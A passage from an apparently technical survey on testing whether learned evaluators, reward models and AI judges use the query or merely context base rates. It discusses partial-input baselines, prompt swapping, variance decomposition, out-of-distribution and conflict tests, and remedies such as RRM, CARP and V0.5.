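The best-known content-blind baselines come from natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The answer depends on both sentences, so a model that reads only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing among the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. The classifier was correct on about 67% of SNLI, a dataset built from photo captions, and 53% of MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text. Always choosing the most common label is correct about 35% of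 the time.

The way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses explains this. Each worker received a caption as the premise (the withheld query X) and wrote one hypothesis (the context C) for each label. Many used words like "nobody" for a contradiction, and general words like "outdoors" for a sentence that the caption implied. The base rate of each label therefore varies with the wording of the hypothesis, and a model can learn these base rates without reading any premise.

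In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited a current dataset, EmoPrefer-V2, in the same way. Each example has a video clip, two descriptions of the emotions in it written by different AI models, and a person's choice of the better description. C is the length of each description and which model wrote it. X is the video and what the descriptions claim about it.

A rule that looked only at who wrote each text, and picked the author that had won more often in the training data, matched the human choice on 66% of 1,625 pairs. Its weighted F1, a score close to accuracy here, was 64.8. A small regression that also used the texts' lengths scored 65.8. Judges with 7 billion parameters, trained on the same labels, scored 66.5 from the texts alone and between 66.8 and 67.2 when also given the video. Requiring the judges to write out their reasoning first lowered the score to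 59.7.

The judges were not told who wrote each description. But a classifier that only counted words could identify the author from the text 99.5% of the time, so withholding the names did not hide the authorship. Win rates ranged from 32% to 79% across authors, so knowing the author would help a judge predict which descriptions won.

A large judge sees the query and a small regression does not, but the judge may also extract more from the context. A cleaner comparison trains the same kind of model with and without the query. Yang and colleagues came close to this when they compared judges on 310 pairs of similar length. The judge that read only the texts scored 65.6, and one that also received video and sound scored 65.3. The margin of error is about five points either way, so the video and sound could have helped a little, but there is no sign of this in the scores.

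When contexts are long texts and we can't count the successes in each one, we can also estimate the loss floor H(Y | C) by measuring a content-blind baseline's loss on new data. This estimate will be too high if the baseline is weak.

### How a baseline can mislead

A dataset can be full of patterns that give away the label even when a hypothesis-only baseline fails. If someone wrote the correct label into every premise, a hypothesis-only model would still score at chance, and the dataset would be useless for testing inference. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) make this argument in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They built artificial datasets with a trivial pattern that no model can find from one sentence alone, then looked for such patterns in SNLI. By giving a hypothesis-only model some trivial patterns from the premise, they solved 15% of the examples that such models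 get wrong, which researchers had come to regard as the hard ones.

The same thing could happen with an evaluator like V0. Suppose its training problems came from two collections, an easy one that numbers its problems and a hard one that doesn't. The evaluator could then use the numbering in the query to predict success without judging the problem. A content-blind baseline can't reveal that the numbering predicts success, because it never receives the problems.

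The opposite mistake is to conclude from a successful baseline that a model trained on the full input ignores X. In *Partial-input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*, where "context" means the premise (X here), Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) prepared 600 examples with edited premises to test whether a model trained on both sentences would override the answer suggested by the hypothesis alone. The model could still take the premise into account, although its training data were full of artifacts.

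In the running example of the weak system W and the strong system S, the base-rate predictor and the full conditional are equally accurate. A tester who saw a content-blind baseline match a full evaluator's accuracy might wrongly conclude that the evaluator had learned only the base rates.

Testers often then score the evaluator only on the cases that the baseline gets wrong. Yang and colleagues had 552 such pairs, on which the human choice contradicted the authors' win rates. Their trained judges scored between 20 and 42 on these pairs, which the paper describes as far below the 50 of random guessing. But a low score on these cases is not in itself a fault, because the tester selected them by their outcomes. In the running example, the base-rate predictor is wrong when W succeeds or S fails. The full conditional makes the same forecasts, so it also gets all of these cases wrong, even though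 no evaluator can do better overall.

Counting how often the evaluator is right when it disagrees with the baseline is more informative. If we treat Yang and colleagues' scores as plain accuracies, the text judge disagreed with the win-rate rule on about 218 pairs and was right on about 113 of them. That is barely better than chance, so whatever the judge took from the texts beyond their authorship improved its accuracy little on this dataset. Each label came from a single annotator, which limits how well any judge could do.

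The human choices were not necessarily superficial, since an author that wins 79% of its comparisons may describe the videos more accurately. Yang and colleagues also trained a judge whose score they forced to be unrelated to length and win rate, and it fell to 50.5. They note that the constraint may have removed real differences in quality between authors.

### Replacing the query in a finished evaluator

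To audit a finished evaluator, the tester scores held-out cases, changes the query while keeping the context identical, and scores them again. The result depends on what replaces the query.

The simplest way to remove the query is to delete it, but this can leave a malformed input, such as a "Problem" heading with nothing below it. A tester can instead replace the query with text that has no content, as in contextual calibration. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced this method in *Calibrate Before Use* for language models that classify a text after seeing a few examples. They gave the model "N/A" in place of the text and recorded the probability of each label. A model that favours one label for "N/A" is biased by the examples and the format, so they adjusted its outputs until every label had the same probability for "N/A".

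The text substituted for the query may have associations of its own. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that a task's general vocabulary can push a model towards a label, so they used random words from the task's texts instead of "N/A". A careful tester would try several substitutes and check that the results agree.

This can help diagnose any evaluator, because the evaluator's output for an empty query estimates the base rate it has learned for that context. It is suitable as a correction only when the context should not affect the judgment, as with the order in which an AI judge receives two answers. Suppose the full conditional gave W 0.2 and S 0.8 when the query was empty. Calibrating both to 0.5 would distort its predictions exactly as balancing the training labels within each system does, and it would rate W above S at algebra.

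The third option is to swap in a query from another case, which keeps the input in its normal form. This is close to ideal for a value model because any system can attempt any problem. A swapped pair is therefore as ordinary as the original, and the tester can look up or measure its true outcome.

### How large a change to expect

The size of the change after a swap means little without something to compare it with. A good evaluator also relies on the context, so much of its output should stay the same. The variance of an evaluator's score Ŷ splits into two parts:

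Var(Ŷ) = Var(E[Ŷ | C]) + E[Var(Ŷ | C)].

The term before the plus sign is the variance of the average score across contexts. The term after it is the average variance within a context, where only the query changes. In the running example, the full conditional's scores are 0.4, 0, 0.7 and 0.9, with an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.115. Its averages for the two systems, 0.2 and 0.8, are each 0.3 from the overall average, so the variance between contexts is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance within contexts is 0.04 for W and 0.01 for S, for an average of 0.025.

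| Predictor | Variance between contexts | Variance within contexts | Context's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0.09 | 0 | 100% |
| Query-only | 0 | 0.0025 | 0% |
| Additive | 0.09 | 0.0025 | 97% |
| Full conditional | 0.09 | 0.025 | 78% |

Context therefore accounts for 78% of the variance in the best possible evaluator's output. A tester who treated this share as a defect in a real evaluator would prefer worse evaluators, such as the query-only predictor, which has the lowest share in the table and is almost useless.

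If the tester replaces each query with a random one that could equally well have occurred in that context, the correlation between the old and new scores equals the context's share of the score variance. In this example, the full conditional gives a correlation of 0.78, so a value that high is not evidence that the query hardly matters. The average squared change in the score is twice the variance within contexts, or 0.05 for the full conditional.

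The effect on performance depends heavily on the measure. After a random swap, the full conditional's yes-or-no forecasts don't change, so its accuracy stays at 80%. A tester who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the query doesn't matter. But the full conditional's pooled AUC falls from 0.875 to 0.80, and its within-context AUC falls from 0.734 to 0.5.

Swapping the query raises the full conditional's squared error from 0.135 to 0.185, which is worse than the base-rate predictor's 0.16. If the full conditional predicted the base rate for an empty query, its error would be 0.16. So we should expect swapping to increase error more than blanking does when an evaluator uses the query.

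With real data, nobody knows the right share in advance. If each problem is attempted several times, as in V0's data, the tester can estimate the share from the observed success rates, but chance inflates the variance within contexts. In the invented example, ten attempts per problem would add 0.0135 to that variance, and the context's share would appear to be 70%. The tester can estimate the extra variance from the same success rates and subtract it.

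Even an exact match would show only that the evaluator varies its score by the right amount. If the full conditional's algebra and geometry scores were reversed, so that W got 0 and 0.4 and S got 0.9 and 0.7, its context share would still be 78% and swapping the query would change its scores just as much. But its within-context AUC would be 0.266, far below chance.

### Reward models without their prompts

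People testing a reward model usually withhold the prompt (the user's question or the conversation so far) and leave the responses in place. In this audit, X is the prompt alone and C is the pair of responses, although the full query a reward model judges also includes the responses. A base-rate predictor here is a model that prefers the same response whatever the user asked.

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which people chose the better of two replies. They removed more and more of the prompt, which they call the "context", starting from the beginning of each conversation.

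| Share of the conversation removed | 0% | 50% | 90% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.9% | 68.5% | 61.8% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the reward model has learned a shortcut and relies mostly on the response. Their figures do show that the response contains a good deal of the answer. But they deleted text from the start of the conversation, and in their own analysis the passages that matter for judging a reply tend to be near the end. Removing the first 90% of the text lowered performance by 3.5 percentage points, and removing the next 7% lowered it by another 6.6. This reward model evidently used the last part of the conversation, and we don't know how much the earlier parts should have mattered. Deleting the relevant passages first would have been a harder test.

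They tried something closer to that in a few cases, rewriting key parts of a conversation so that a previously good reply no longer suited it. The reward stayed fairly high, and in one example it rose from 2.87 to 2.95. This is better evidence of neglect than the deletions, because the correct judgement had changed and the reward should have fallen. However, there were only a few examples, and they were chosen by hand.

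Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models on mathematics, where labels are less subjective. They collected 32 solutions to each problem, scored them with the problem statement present, removed or swapped for another, and measured the absolute change in score. Removing the problem changed the scores least, and less than removing half of the solution did. Swapping it for another problem changed them more, and replacing the problem's numbers with random ones changed them most.

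They also had the reward model choose the best of several solutions from a 7-billion-parameter language model, and averaged the accuracy over four test sets.

| Solutions to choose from | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model receives the problem | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| Reward model doesn't receive the problem | 65.3% | 66.0% | 66.1% |

Without any reward model, the average was 64.4%. The reward model therefore kept about four fifths of its benefit without the problem in its input when there were 16 solutions, but only half when there were four. The whole benefit was about two percentage points, so a loss would be hard to detect.

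Xu and colleagues go further than their results when they infer that reward models check whether a solution is coherent and have little need to understand the question. A written solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem and says what it is solving for, so a reader who sees only the solution can often reconstruct the task and check the algebra. Even an excellent mathematician would score most solutions much the same without the problem statement. In the earlier notation, I(Y; X | C) may be small because C already contains most of X.

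The reward models' scores changed when the problems were exchanged, so the models do use the problem. But a correct solution to one problem is almost always a wrong answer to another, so its score should drop to near zero. The same is true when only the numbers change. A sound evaluator would therefore respond about equally to both changes, but these reward models responded less when the whole problem was different. That looks like a fault, although an absolute change doesn't show whether the score went down or up.

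Unfamiliar inputs could also explain the result. Developers train reward models on responses that people or language models wrote for the given prompt, so a model may never have seen an empty prompt, or a solution about trains paired with a question about triangles. If so, its training didn't determine what it should output for them. A small change in output might mean that the model ignores all prompts, or only those that make no sense with the response. A large change might come from the strangeness of the input, not the prompt's content. One precaution is to blank the query in a random share of the training examples. Blank queries are then familiar, and the output that minimises cross-entropy for them is the base rate, so the tester knows what to expect.

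### Splitting the reward into two parts

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, use many swaps rather than one. They computed the reward gap for each pair of responses, which is the preferred response's score minus the other's, using a published reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B. Then they recomputed the gap with prompts drawn at random from the rest of the dataset. The gaps stayed centred around their original values. By this measure, the responses largely determined the preference, whatever the prompt.

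However, the pairs came from two datasets on which the reward model had been trained. It could have memorised which response won, in which case it would still score that response higher after the prompt changed. Repeating the test on new pairs would distinguish memorisation from a general tendency to ignore prompts.

Mao and colleagues then divide the reward for a prompt x and response y into a prompt-related part and a prompt-free part that depends only on the response:

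r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y).

They use the Bradley–Terry model, so they work with gaps. Let Δ(x) be the reward gap between two given responses under prompt x. With σ as before, the prompt-free gap is the number d for which

the average over prompts of σ(Δ(x) − d) = 1/2.

Once d is subtracted from the reward gap between the two responses, the reward model favours neither on average over prompts. The gap that remains under a given prompt is the prompt-related part. The average preference falls steadily as d rises, so binary search can find d without the need to train a second reward model.

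Mao and colleagues show that averaging the rewards themselves, though simpler, can be misleading. Suppose one response has a reward of 1,000,000 on one prompt in a thousand and 0 on the others, while its rival has 0 on that prompt and 1 on the others. The first response averages 1,000 and the rival 0.999, although the rival wins on 99.9% of prompts. A probability of preference means the same thing for every prompt, even though the scale of the rewards can differ.

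The answer also depends on how much weight each prompt gets. In principle, each prompt should be weighted in proportion to how likely it is to have produced the two responses. That probability is often unknown, so Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight p and divide the rest equally among the others. Suppose a pair of responses has a gap of 3 under its own prompt and 1 under one other. With equal weights, the prompt-free gap is 2, and the original prompt adds 1. With p = 0.9, the prompt-free gap is 2.8. With p = 1, it is 3, so the whole preference counts as prompt-free, even though the gap is two thirds smaller under the other prompt. The prompt-free share of a reward is therefore hard to interpret unless the weight is also reported.

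Mao and colleagues use the split to choose training examples. At each step, the reward model trains on the pairs whose two responses have similar prompt-free rewards, and most of the other pairs return to the pool for later. On a dataset constructed so that 80% of the preferred responses were the longer ones, this method raised the average score on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for testing reward models, from 50.6 to 55.8. With ordinary data and an 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the score from 0.72 to 0.82.

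Some of the prompt-free gap is surely good judgement, although they regard it as prejudice about the responses and want it to be as small as possible. A clear and truthful reply is better than a garbled one under nearly every prompt that could have produced either, so a reward model without this preference would ignore a legitimate base rate. The improvement on RewardBench shows that their training method helps, but not that the ideal prompt-free gap is zero.

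Mao and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models need not be a sum of two parts, and that their estimates are too rough to use the prompt-related part as a score by itself. They apply the method only to reward models that output a single number for each response. They warn that rewards derived from the probabilities a language model gives to a response can be very unstable when the prompt and response are mismatched.

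### Training on mismatched pairs

If mismatched inputs are unfamiliar because training never includes them, a developer can add them to the training data. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) builds extra training examples by pairing each prompt with responses from other examples. It labels a response written for the prompt as better than one written for a different prompt, and two responses written for other prompts as a tie.

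Adding these examples penalizes a reward model for ignoring the prompt. Suppose the longer response wins 80% of the original comparisons, so a reward model could reach 80% accuracy by counting words. In the added examples, a long response written for a different prompt loses to a short one written for the current prompt, and two responses written for other prompts tie whatever their lengths. No score that depends only on the responses can fit both the original and the added examples.

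Liu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model in this way, and its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. They then used reward models trained with and without the extra examples to train language models. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate was 52.5% with the extra examples and 33.5% without. Since this win rate corrects for length, the gain suggests that the reward model had become less dependent on length.

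Mao and colleagues reproduced the method as a baseline for their own. Their method improved RewardBench scores more, but the baseline still gained four to five points, so the benefit doesn't depend on one laboratory's data.

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that training on these examples removes the influence of features like length, but that conclusion seems too strong. The original comparisons are still in the data, and longer responses still win 80% of them. A reward model could learn to check whether each response is on topic for the prompt, and to prefer the longer one when both are. It would then fit all the added examples and most of the original ones without judging which on-topic response answers the question better.

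In an audit, such a reward model would react strongly to a swapped prompt because the swap puts the response off topic. A tester would take this as proof that the model uses the prompt. Once a developer has trained on mismatched pairs, swapping in unrelated prompts mostly tests whether the training worked. The tester then needs prompts that keep both responses on topic but change which one is better.

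*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative, CARP, that leaves the pairs unchanged. A small decoder predicts a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, and a large error suggests that the response has little to do with the prompt. CARP adds the difference between the two responses' errors to the reward model's training loss, which in effect penalizes straying from the prompt.

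| Accuracy on RewardBench | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.5% | 83.2% |
| Mismatched pairs (RRM) | 75.5% | 85.9% |
| CARP | 74.5% | 86.8% |

The two remedies perform similarly, and which one does better depends on the size of the model. The comparison also required changing RRM, which Liu and colleagues designed for a reward model that takes both responses as input together and can output a tie.

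The CARP paper tested attention to topic by rewriting good responses into two longer versions, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted away from the question. The ordinary reward model, with 9 billion parameters, preferred the on-topic version 50% of the time, which is chance level. With CARP, it did so 64.2% of the time. These figures come from about 100 helpfulness questions, so each could be off by roughly ten points.

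The decoder's error is little help in choosing between two on-topic responses. Used alone, it matched people's preference 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues regard this as a merit because it means the signal adds something the human labels don't already contain. It also means the reward model still has to learn about the quality of on-topic answers from the original comparisons.

Both remedies lowered accuracy on safety questions in these experiments. For the larger model, it fell from 89.7% to 88.2% with CARP and to 81.0% with mismatched pairs, while accuracy on reasoning rose with both. The best reply to a harmful request is often a refusal, and refusals can look much the same whatever the request, so a decoder can't reconstruct the prompt from one. The re-pairing rule also marks a refusal borrowed from another example as the loser, even where refusing would be right. To limit the damage,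 CARP turns off its penalty for the most extreme 7% of training pairs, but its safety score is still below that of ordinary training. In Mao and colleagues' runs, however, mismatched pairs raised the safety score from 0.67 to 0.75 for the 8-billion model, so the loss may depend on the training data or on how the developer handles ties.

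## What can out-of-distribution checks show?

An out-of-distribution check tests the evaluator on real cases that differ from its training data in a known way, such as a new system or a new subject. Blanking or mismatching a query may also create an input unlike anything in training, but the cases in this check still make sense. An evaluator that repeats base rates makes different errors on them than one that uses the query.

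### Five kinds of shift

Suppose the four predictors were trained on the algebra and geometry results of the weak system W and the strong system S. The context is a record of past results, as in V0, so a predictor that uses the context can read a system's current base rate from it. The training data also included a few odd problems, too few to change the other averages.

| Shift | Test case | Base-rate | Query-only | Additive | Full conditional |
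|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out query | W, new algebra problem | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| New system | N (solves 60% of algebra, 20% of geometry), algebra problem | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| New subject | S, probability problem (S solves 30% of these) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Changed base rate | W, algebra problem, but 80% of W's record is now geometry | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.4 |
| Conflict | S, problem that no system solves | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
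| Conflict | S, problem that W always solves and S never does | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

The full conditional is right in every row by definition, but a trained evaluator is not guaranteed to be. The training data contain no probability problems, so an evaluator could match the full conditional perfectly on algebra and geometry and still output anything for probability. Similarly, if the context were only a system's name, no predictor could determine the base rate of N.

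Changing the base rate is an easy test. W is as good at algebra as before, and only the mix of problems in its record has changed. A tester could draw two records for W, one with 80% geometry and one with 80% algebra, and ask about the same algebra problem both times. The base-rate predictor's output would rise from 0.08 to 0.32, while the full conditional would stay at 0.4. The tester has to hold the system fixed, because base rates also change when a system improves, and a good evaluator's predictions should then change too.

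The conflict row with a problem that defeats S but not W is the more informative of the two, because only the full conditional predicts the result correctly. In the other row, no system can solve the problem, so the query-only predictor also correctly outputs 0 for S, and a low prediction shows only that the evaluator recognises hard problems. Problems that defeat S but not W are rare, and the tester has to confirm them with fresh attempts, as with reversal pairs.

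### Remembering queries instead of judging them

Switching to held-out queries doesn't affect any of the four predictors, because each uses at most the type of problem. The check helps detect a different kind of evaluator that has memorised how often each training problem was solved. Such an evaluator's scores vary from problem to problem, so it isn't repeating the base rate, but it isn't judging the problems either.

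Zhang and colleagues checked for this with the stricter version of their test, in which all test problems are held out.

| Measure on held-out queries | V0 (1.5B / 4B / 7B) | Ordinary value model (1.5B / 4B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Within-context AUC | 0.710 / 0.689 / 0.693 | 0.560 / 0.512 / 0.527 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.895 / 0.804 / 0.840 | 0.467 / 0.304 / 0.507 |
| Mean squared error | 0.139 / 0.138 / 0.165 | 0.267 / 0.474 / 0.583 |

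In the standard version of the test, V0's AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91, and the ordinary value model's was between 0.83 and 0.90. On held-out queries, V0 kept about half of its advantage over random guessing (an AUC of 0.5), while the ordinary value model kept between 3% and 18%. Most of the ordinary model's advantage in the standard test probably came from memorizing how the policy had done on the problems.

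V0 learned something that applies to new problems. On those problems, its AUC fell by 19 to 22 points, while its pairwise accuracy fell by 5 to 12 percentage points. V0 therefore keeps most of its ability to pick the stronger checkpoint, which a base-rate predictor also has, but loses much of its ability to rank problems.

Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the two versions also use different test problems. The standard version tests V0 on the problems the policy was training on at that step, while the strict version uses about 200 reserved problems per checkpoint. The reserved problems may be harder to rank.

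Two other results suggest that this matters. Zhang and colleagues report that V0's AUC in the standard version was above 0.85 from the first step. If V0 trained in step with the policy, as they describe, it could have memorized almost nothing by then. The ordinary value model scored between 0.64 and 0.73 during the policy's first pass through the data, before it could have seen the policy's earlier attempts at most of the problems. That is well above its 0.51 to 0.56 on held-out queries, although its initial training on the base model's results may have included some of the same problems.

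A cleaner experiment would keep the same test problems and checkpoints and train two copies of the evaluator, one with earlier results on those problems and one without. The difference between their scores would measure the effect of memory alone. The tester should also look for near-copies. Zhang and colleagues separated problems by identification number, which wouldn't catch a training problem that reappears with different wording.

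### What V0's other transfers leave out

Zhang and colleagues also trained V0 on one kind of data and tested it on another. The shifts were from early checkpoints to late ones, from weaker models to stronger ones, and from the mathematics problems of DAPO-Math to two harder or broader sets: the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They chart the AUCs and describe them as stable and high in every case.

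This is evidence against a pure base-rate predictor but not against the query-only predictor, because a general sense of which problems are hard would also transfer from one model to another. The chart has no other evaluator for comparison. The AIME result is also imprecise because the two contests together have only 60 problems. If a policy solves a quarter of them, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09.

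AUC also ignores the level of the predictions, which a shift to harder problems is most likely to upset. Suppose a policy solves 10% of one kind of problem and 30% of another, and the evaluator predicts 60% and 80%. The order is right, so the AUC is as high as it would be with perfect predictions. But with eight attempts per problem, V0's formula for the value of attempts gives the easier kind a higher value under the true rates (5.14 against 3.76) and the harder kind a higher value under the predicted rates (3.19 against 1.60). Using the predictions to assign extra attempts would therefore send them to the wrong problems.

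### Crossing the instruction with the background

Conflict cases are most informative when the tester can tell what the evaluator used if it didn't use the content. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) designed such a test for robot policies, which receive camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These policies don't predict outcomes, but the design also applies to evaluators, with the instruction corresponding to the query and the scene's appearance to the context.

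In one simulated task, a robot has to put a cube on a mat to its left or right. During training, the background was always brown when the instruction was "left" and white when it was "right", so a policy could succeed without using the instruction. Gerigk and colleagues then paired "left" with white and "right" with brown. They measured how often the robot completed the instructed task and how often it attempted the task that matched the background, which they call the shortcut rate.

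| Policy | Success, familiar pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Shortcut rate, crossed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |

All three policies fail the crossed test, so success rates alone don't show which ones depend on the background. The shortcut rate shows that SmolVLA-V1 and π0 followed the background every time, while SmolVLA never did. SmolVLA failed for some other reason, perhaps because the combination was unfamiliar. Failure under a shift is therefore not enough to show that a model uses a shortcut, and the tester also has to check whether the errors are the ones the shortcut would produce.

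An out-of-distribution check of an evaluator involves looking at the prediction itself, such as its prediction for S on the problem that W solves and S doesn't. A prediction of about 0.8 means the evaluator is following the base rate, and one near 0 means it is using the pairing of problem and system. A prediction of 0.5 fits neither explanation.

Unlike the background, which has nothing to do with where the cube should go, a base rate is legitimate evidence. If neither the text of the problem nor S's record contains any sign that S will fail, 0.8 is the best available prediction. The tester should therefore count only conflict cases in which the evaluator had enough information to improve on the base rate.

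The result of a check also depends on the strength of the cue. On a physical robot, SmolVLA-V1 had a shortcut rate of 17.5% when only the colour of a cup correlated with the task, and 100% when a blue towel in the background also correlated with it. A test that used only the cup would have greatly understated the problem. Similarly, an evaluator might use the query when two systems have base rates of 0.45 and 0.55 but neglect it when the rates are 0.2 and 0.8.

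Gerigk and colleagues also developed a remedy called task scrubbing. During training, a small classifier learns to identify the task from the visual features, while the policy's visual component learns to make this harder. On the cube task, success on crossed pairs rose to 86% for SmolVLA, 83% for SmolVLA-V1 and 62% for π0, and the shortcut rate was zero for all three. However, they chose the strength of the remedy partly by its results on crossed pairs, using one training run for each model and task, so the improvements may be somewhat overstated. If a developer has tuned an evaluator on conflict cases, the tester needs new conflict cases to check it.

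### Cues that are right half the time

The robots' training data made the cue perfectly reliable, and the test reversed it. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead made the cue useless during training. They gave language models questions with two possible answers and added a claim such as "90% of people choose X". The claim supported the right answer in half the examples and the wrong answer in the other half, so following it gave no advantage on average.

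They trained the models by reinforcement learning. A model earned a reward for a correct answer and a further bonus for resisting a false claim, and it received a penalty for following one. It got no bonus for agreeing with a true claim but lost reward for contradicting one. The training questions came from mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, and the 432 test questions from biology, computer science, economics and health. The robustness rate below is the share of questions on which the answer stayed the same after the claim was added.

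| Qwen3-4B on test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no claim | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| Accuracy, true claim | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| Accuracy, false claim | 70.1% | 83.3% |
| Robustness rate, true claim | 90.4% | 89.7% |
| Robustness rate, false claim | 63.6% | 80.0% |

After training, the judge was more accurate when given a false claim, but claims still influenced its answers. If it ignored the claim, its accuracy would be the same whichever answer the claim supported. Instead, accuracy differed by 13.7 percentage points before training and 8.6 points afterwards. Some of the improvement with false claims comes from better answers in general, since accuracy also rose by 7.4 points with no claim.

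The robustness rate on its own can mislead. A judge that picks the wrong answer both times counts as robust, and one that corrects a mistake after seeing a true claim does not.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of the judge only on false claims. Its robustness rate with false claims was 84.2%, higher than with balanced training, but with true claims the rate fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. The judge had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to oppose the claim. A tester who used only false claims would have rated this judge the best of the three. Conflict tests therefore also need cases where the context points to the right answer.

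The training carried over unevenly to other cues. When irrelevant information favoured the wrong answer, the robustness rate rose from 40.6% to 79.7%. With false claims of expert support, it rose only from 68.5% to 72.9%. When the right answer came second in the list, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9%, so the judge still favoured the first position, perhaps more than before. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that balancing makes only the added cue uninformative and that the model may still use other shortcuts in the data. They also tested only multiple-choice questions, with claims written from templates.

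### Comparing a prediction with new attempts

All these tests take place before an evaluator is used. The check in *V0.5* runs during use and combines each of V0's predictions with the results of at least four new attempts.

Rewards here are 1 for success and −1 for failure, so a success rate of 80% corresponds to an average reward of 0.6. Let V be the predicted average, v the observed average and k the number of attempts. The observed average varies by chance, with a variance of at most 1/k. V0.5 subtracts this amount from the squared disagreement to estimate how far the prediction is off:

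D = max(0, (v − V)² − 1/k).

The weight on the observations is then

w = D / (D + 1/k),

and the combined estimate is wv + (1 − w)V.

Suppose the prediction is 0.6, and the policy succeeds once in four attempts, for an average of −0.5. The squared disagreement is 1.1² = 1.21, and subtracting 1/4 leaves D = 0.96. The weight on the observations is 0.96 / 1.21, or about 0.79, and the combined estimate is −0.27, which corresponds to a success rate of 36%. For a disagreement this large, V0.5 also adds attempts, two at a time, towards a target of about 15. If the policy had succeeded three times in four, the average would have been 0.5, D would have been zero, and V0.5 would have kept the prediction of 0.6.

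The check can detect that a prediction is probably wrong for one problem, but it can't show why. The base-rate predictor would give 0.6 for S on any problem. The same prediction could equally come from an evaluator that used the problem and misjudged it, or from a record that no longer describes the policy. The prediction may also be correct. If the chance of success is 80%, one success or none in four attempts happens 2.7% of the time.

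The threshold also produces many smaller false alarms. When a prediction of 80% is exactly right, the policy still succeeds in two or fewer of its four attempts 18% of the time, and V0.5 then treats the prediction as unreliable. The paper states that such a disagreement exceeds any plausible noise, but that claim is too strong for a threshold of one standard deviation. False alarms are worse with fewer attempts. In a version that used a fixed number of attempts per problem, training failed to converge with one or two, though with four or eight it outperformed standard training with 16.

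### Falling back on a constant

A network can use its input properly in familiar cases and still give the same score to every unfamiliar one. Suppose an evaluator does well on algebra and geometry but gives every problem the same score when tested on probability, a new subject. This doesn't show that it was repeating a base rate on algebra and geometry too.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on images and text from eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. They measured unfamiliarity by how easily a small model could be trained to distinguish the new data from the training data. The more unfamiliar the inputs were, the closer the networks' outputs came to the best constant prediction, which is the one that minimises the training loss without using the input. For a classifier, that is the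 share of each label in the training data. Rubruck and colleagues found similar outputs early in training, but these networks were fully trained and used their inputs well on familiar data.

Kang and colleagues found a likely cause of this tendency inside the networks. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended more on the constants added in each layer. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the constants alone gave an output close to the best constant prediction. The tendency has exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool a network, and the researchers don't claim to know exactly when it occurs.

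These experiments had no separate context, so they don't show what happens when the query is unfamiliar but the context is familiar. An evaluator might output the overall average, or it might output each system's base rate, 0.2 for W and 0.8 for S. V0 seems likely to output the base rate, since its last component predicts roughly the share of successes in the record when the features contain no useful information. In either case, the constant output wouldn't show that the evaluator had ignored the query during training, because an average is also a sensible prediction when no better information is available.

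The constant that an evaluator predicts on unfamiliar inputs may not be the overall base rate. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), reward models learned to predict whether an answer was factually correct. As inputs became less familiar, the predictions moved towards the average reward of the unfamiliar training examples, which were those that required knowledge the model lacked.

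An evaluator that gives the same default score to all unfamiliar queries can appear to judge them well. If 90% of the unfamiliar training examples were failures, the evaluator might give about 0.1 to anything it doesn't recognise. On a set of hard problems from a new subject, that score would be nearly right even if the evaluator hadn't detected that they were hard. The tester can check for this by including easy problems from the same subject, for which 0.1 would be far too low.

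V0's held-out results suggest that learned evaluators don't always fall back on a constant. The ordinary value model's squared error was between 0.267 and 0.583. If values lie between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 can't give an error above 0.25, so the model seems to have made confident mistakes on new problems. The scale is uncertain, however, because Zhang and colleagues report an error of 0.776 for one baseline that ranked problems fairly well, which would be hard to produce if all values lay between 0 and 1.

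### Evaluators that differ only under shift

Two evaluators can be equally good on familiar data and still behave differently on new data. Suppose every geometry problem in the training data has a diagram and no algebra problem does. One evaluator learns that S is better at geometry, and another learns that S is better at problems with diagrams. No test on similar data can distinguish them, but their predictions differ on a geometry problem without a diagram.

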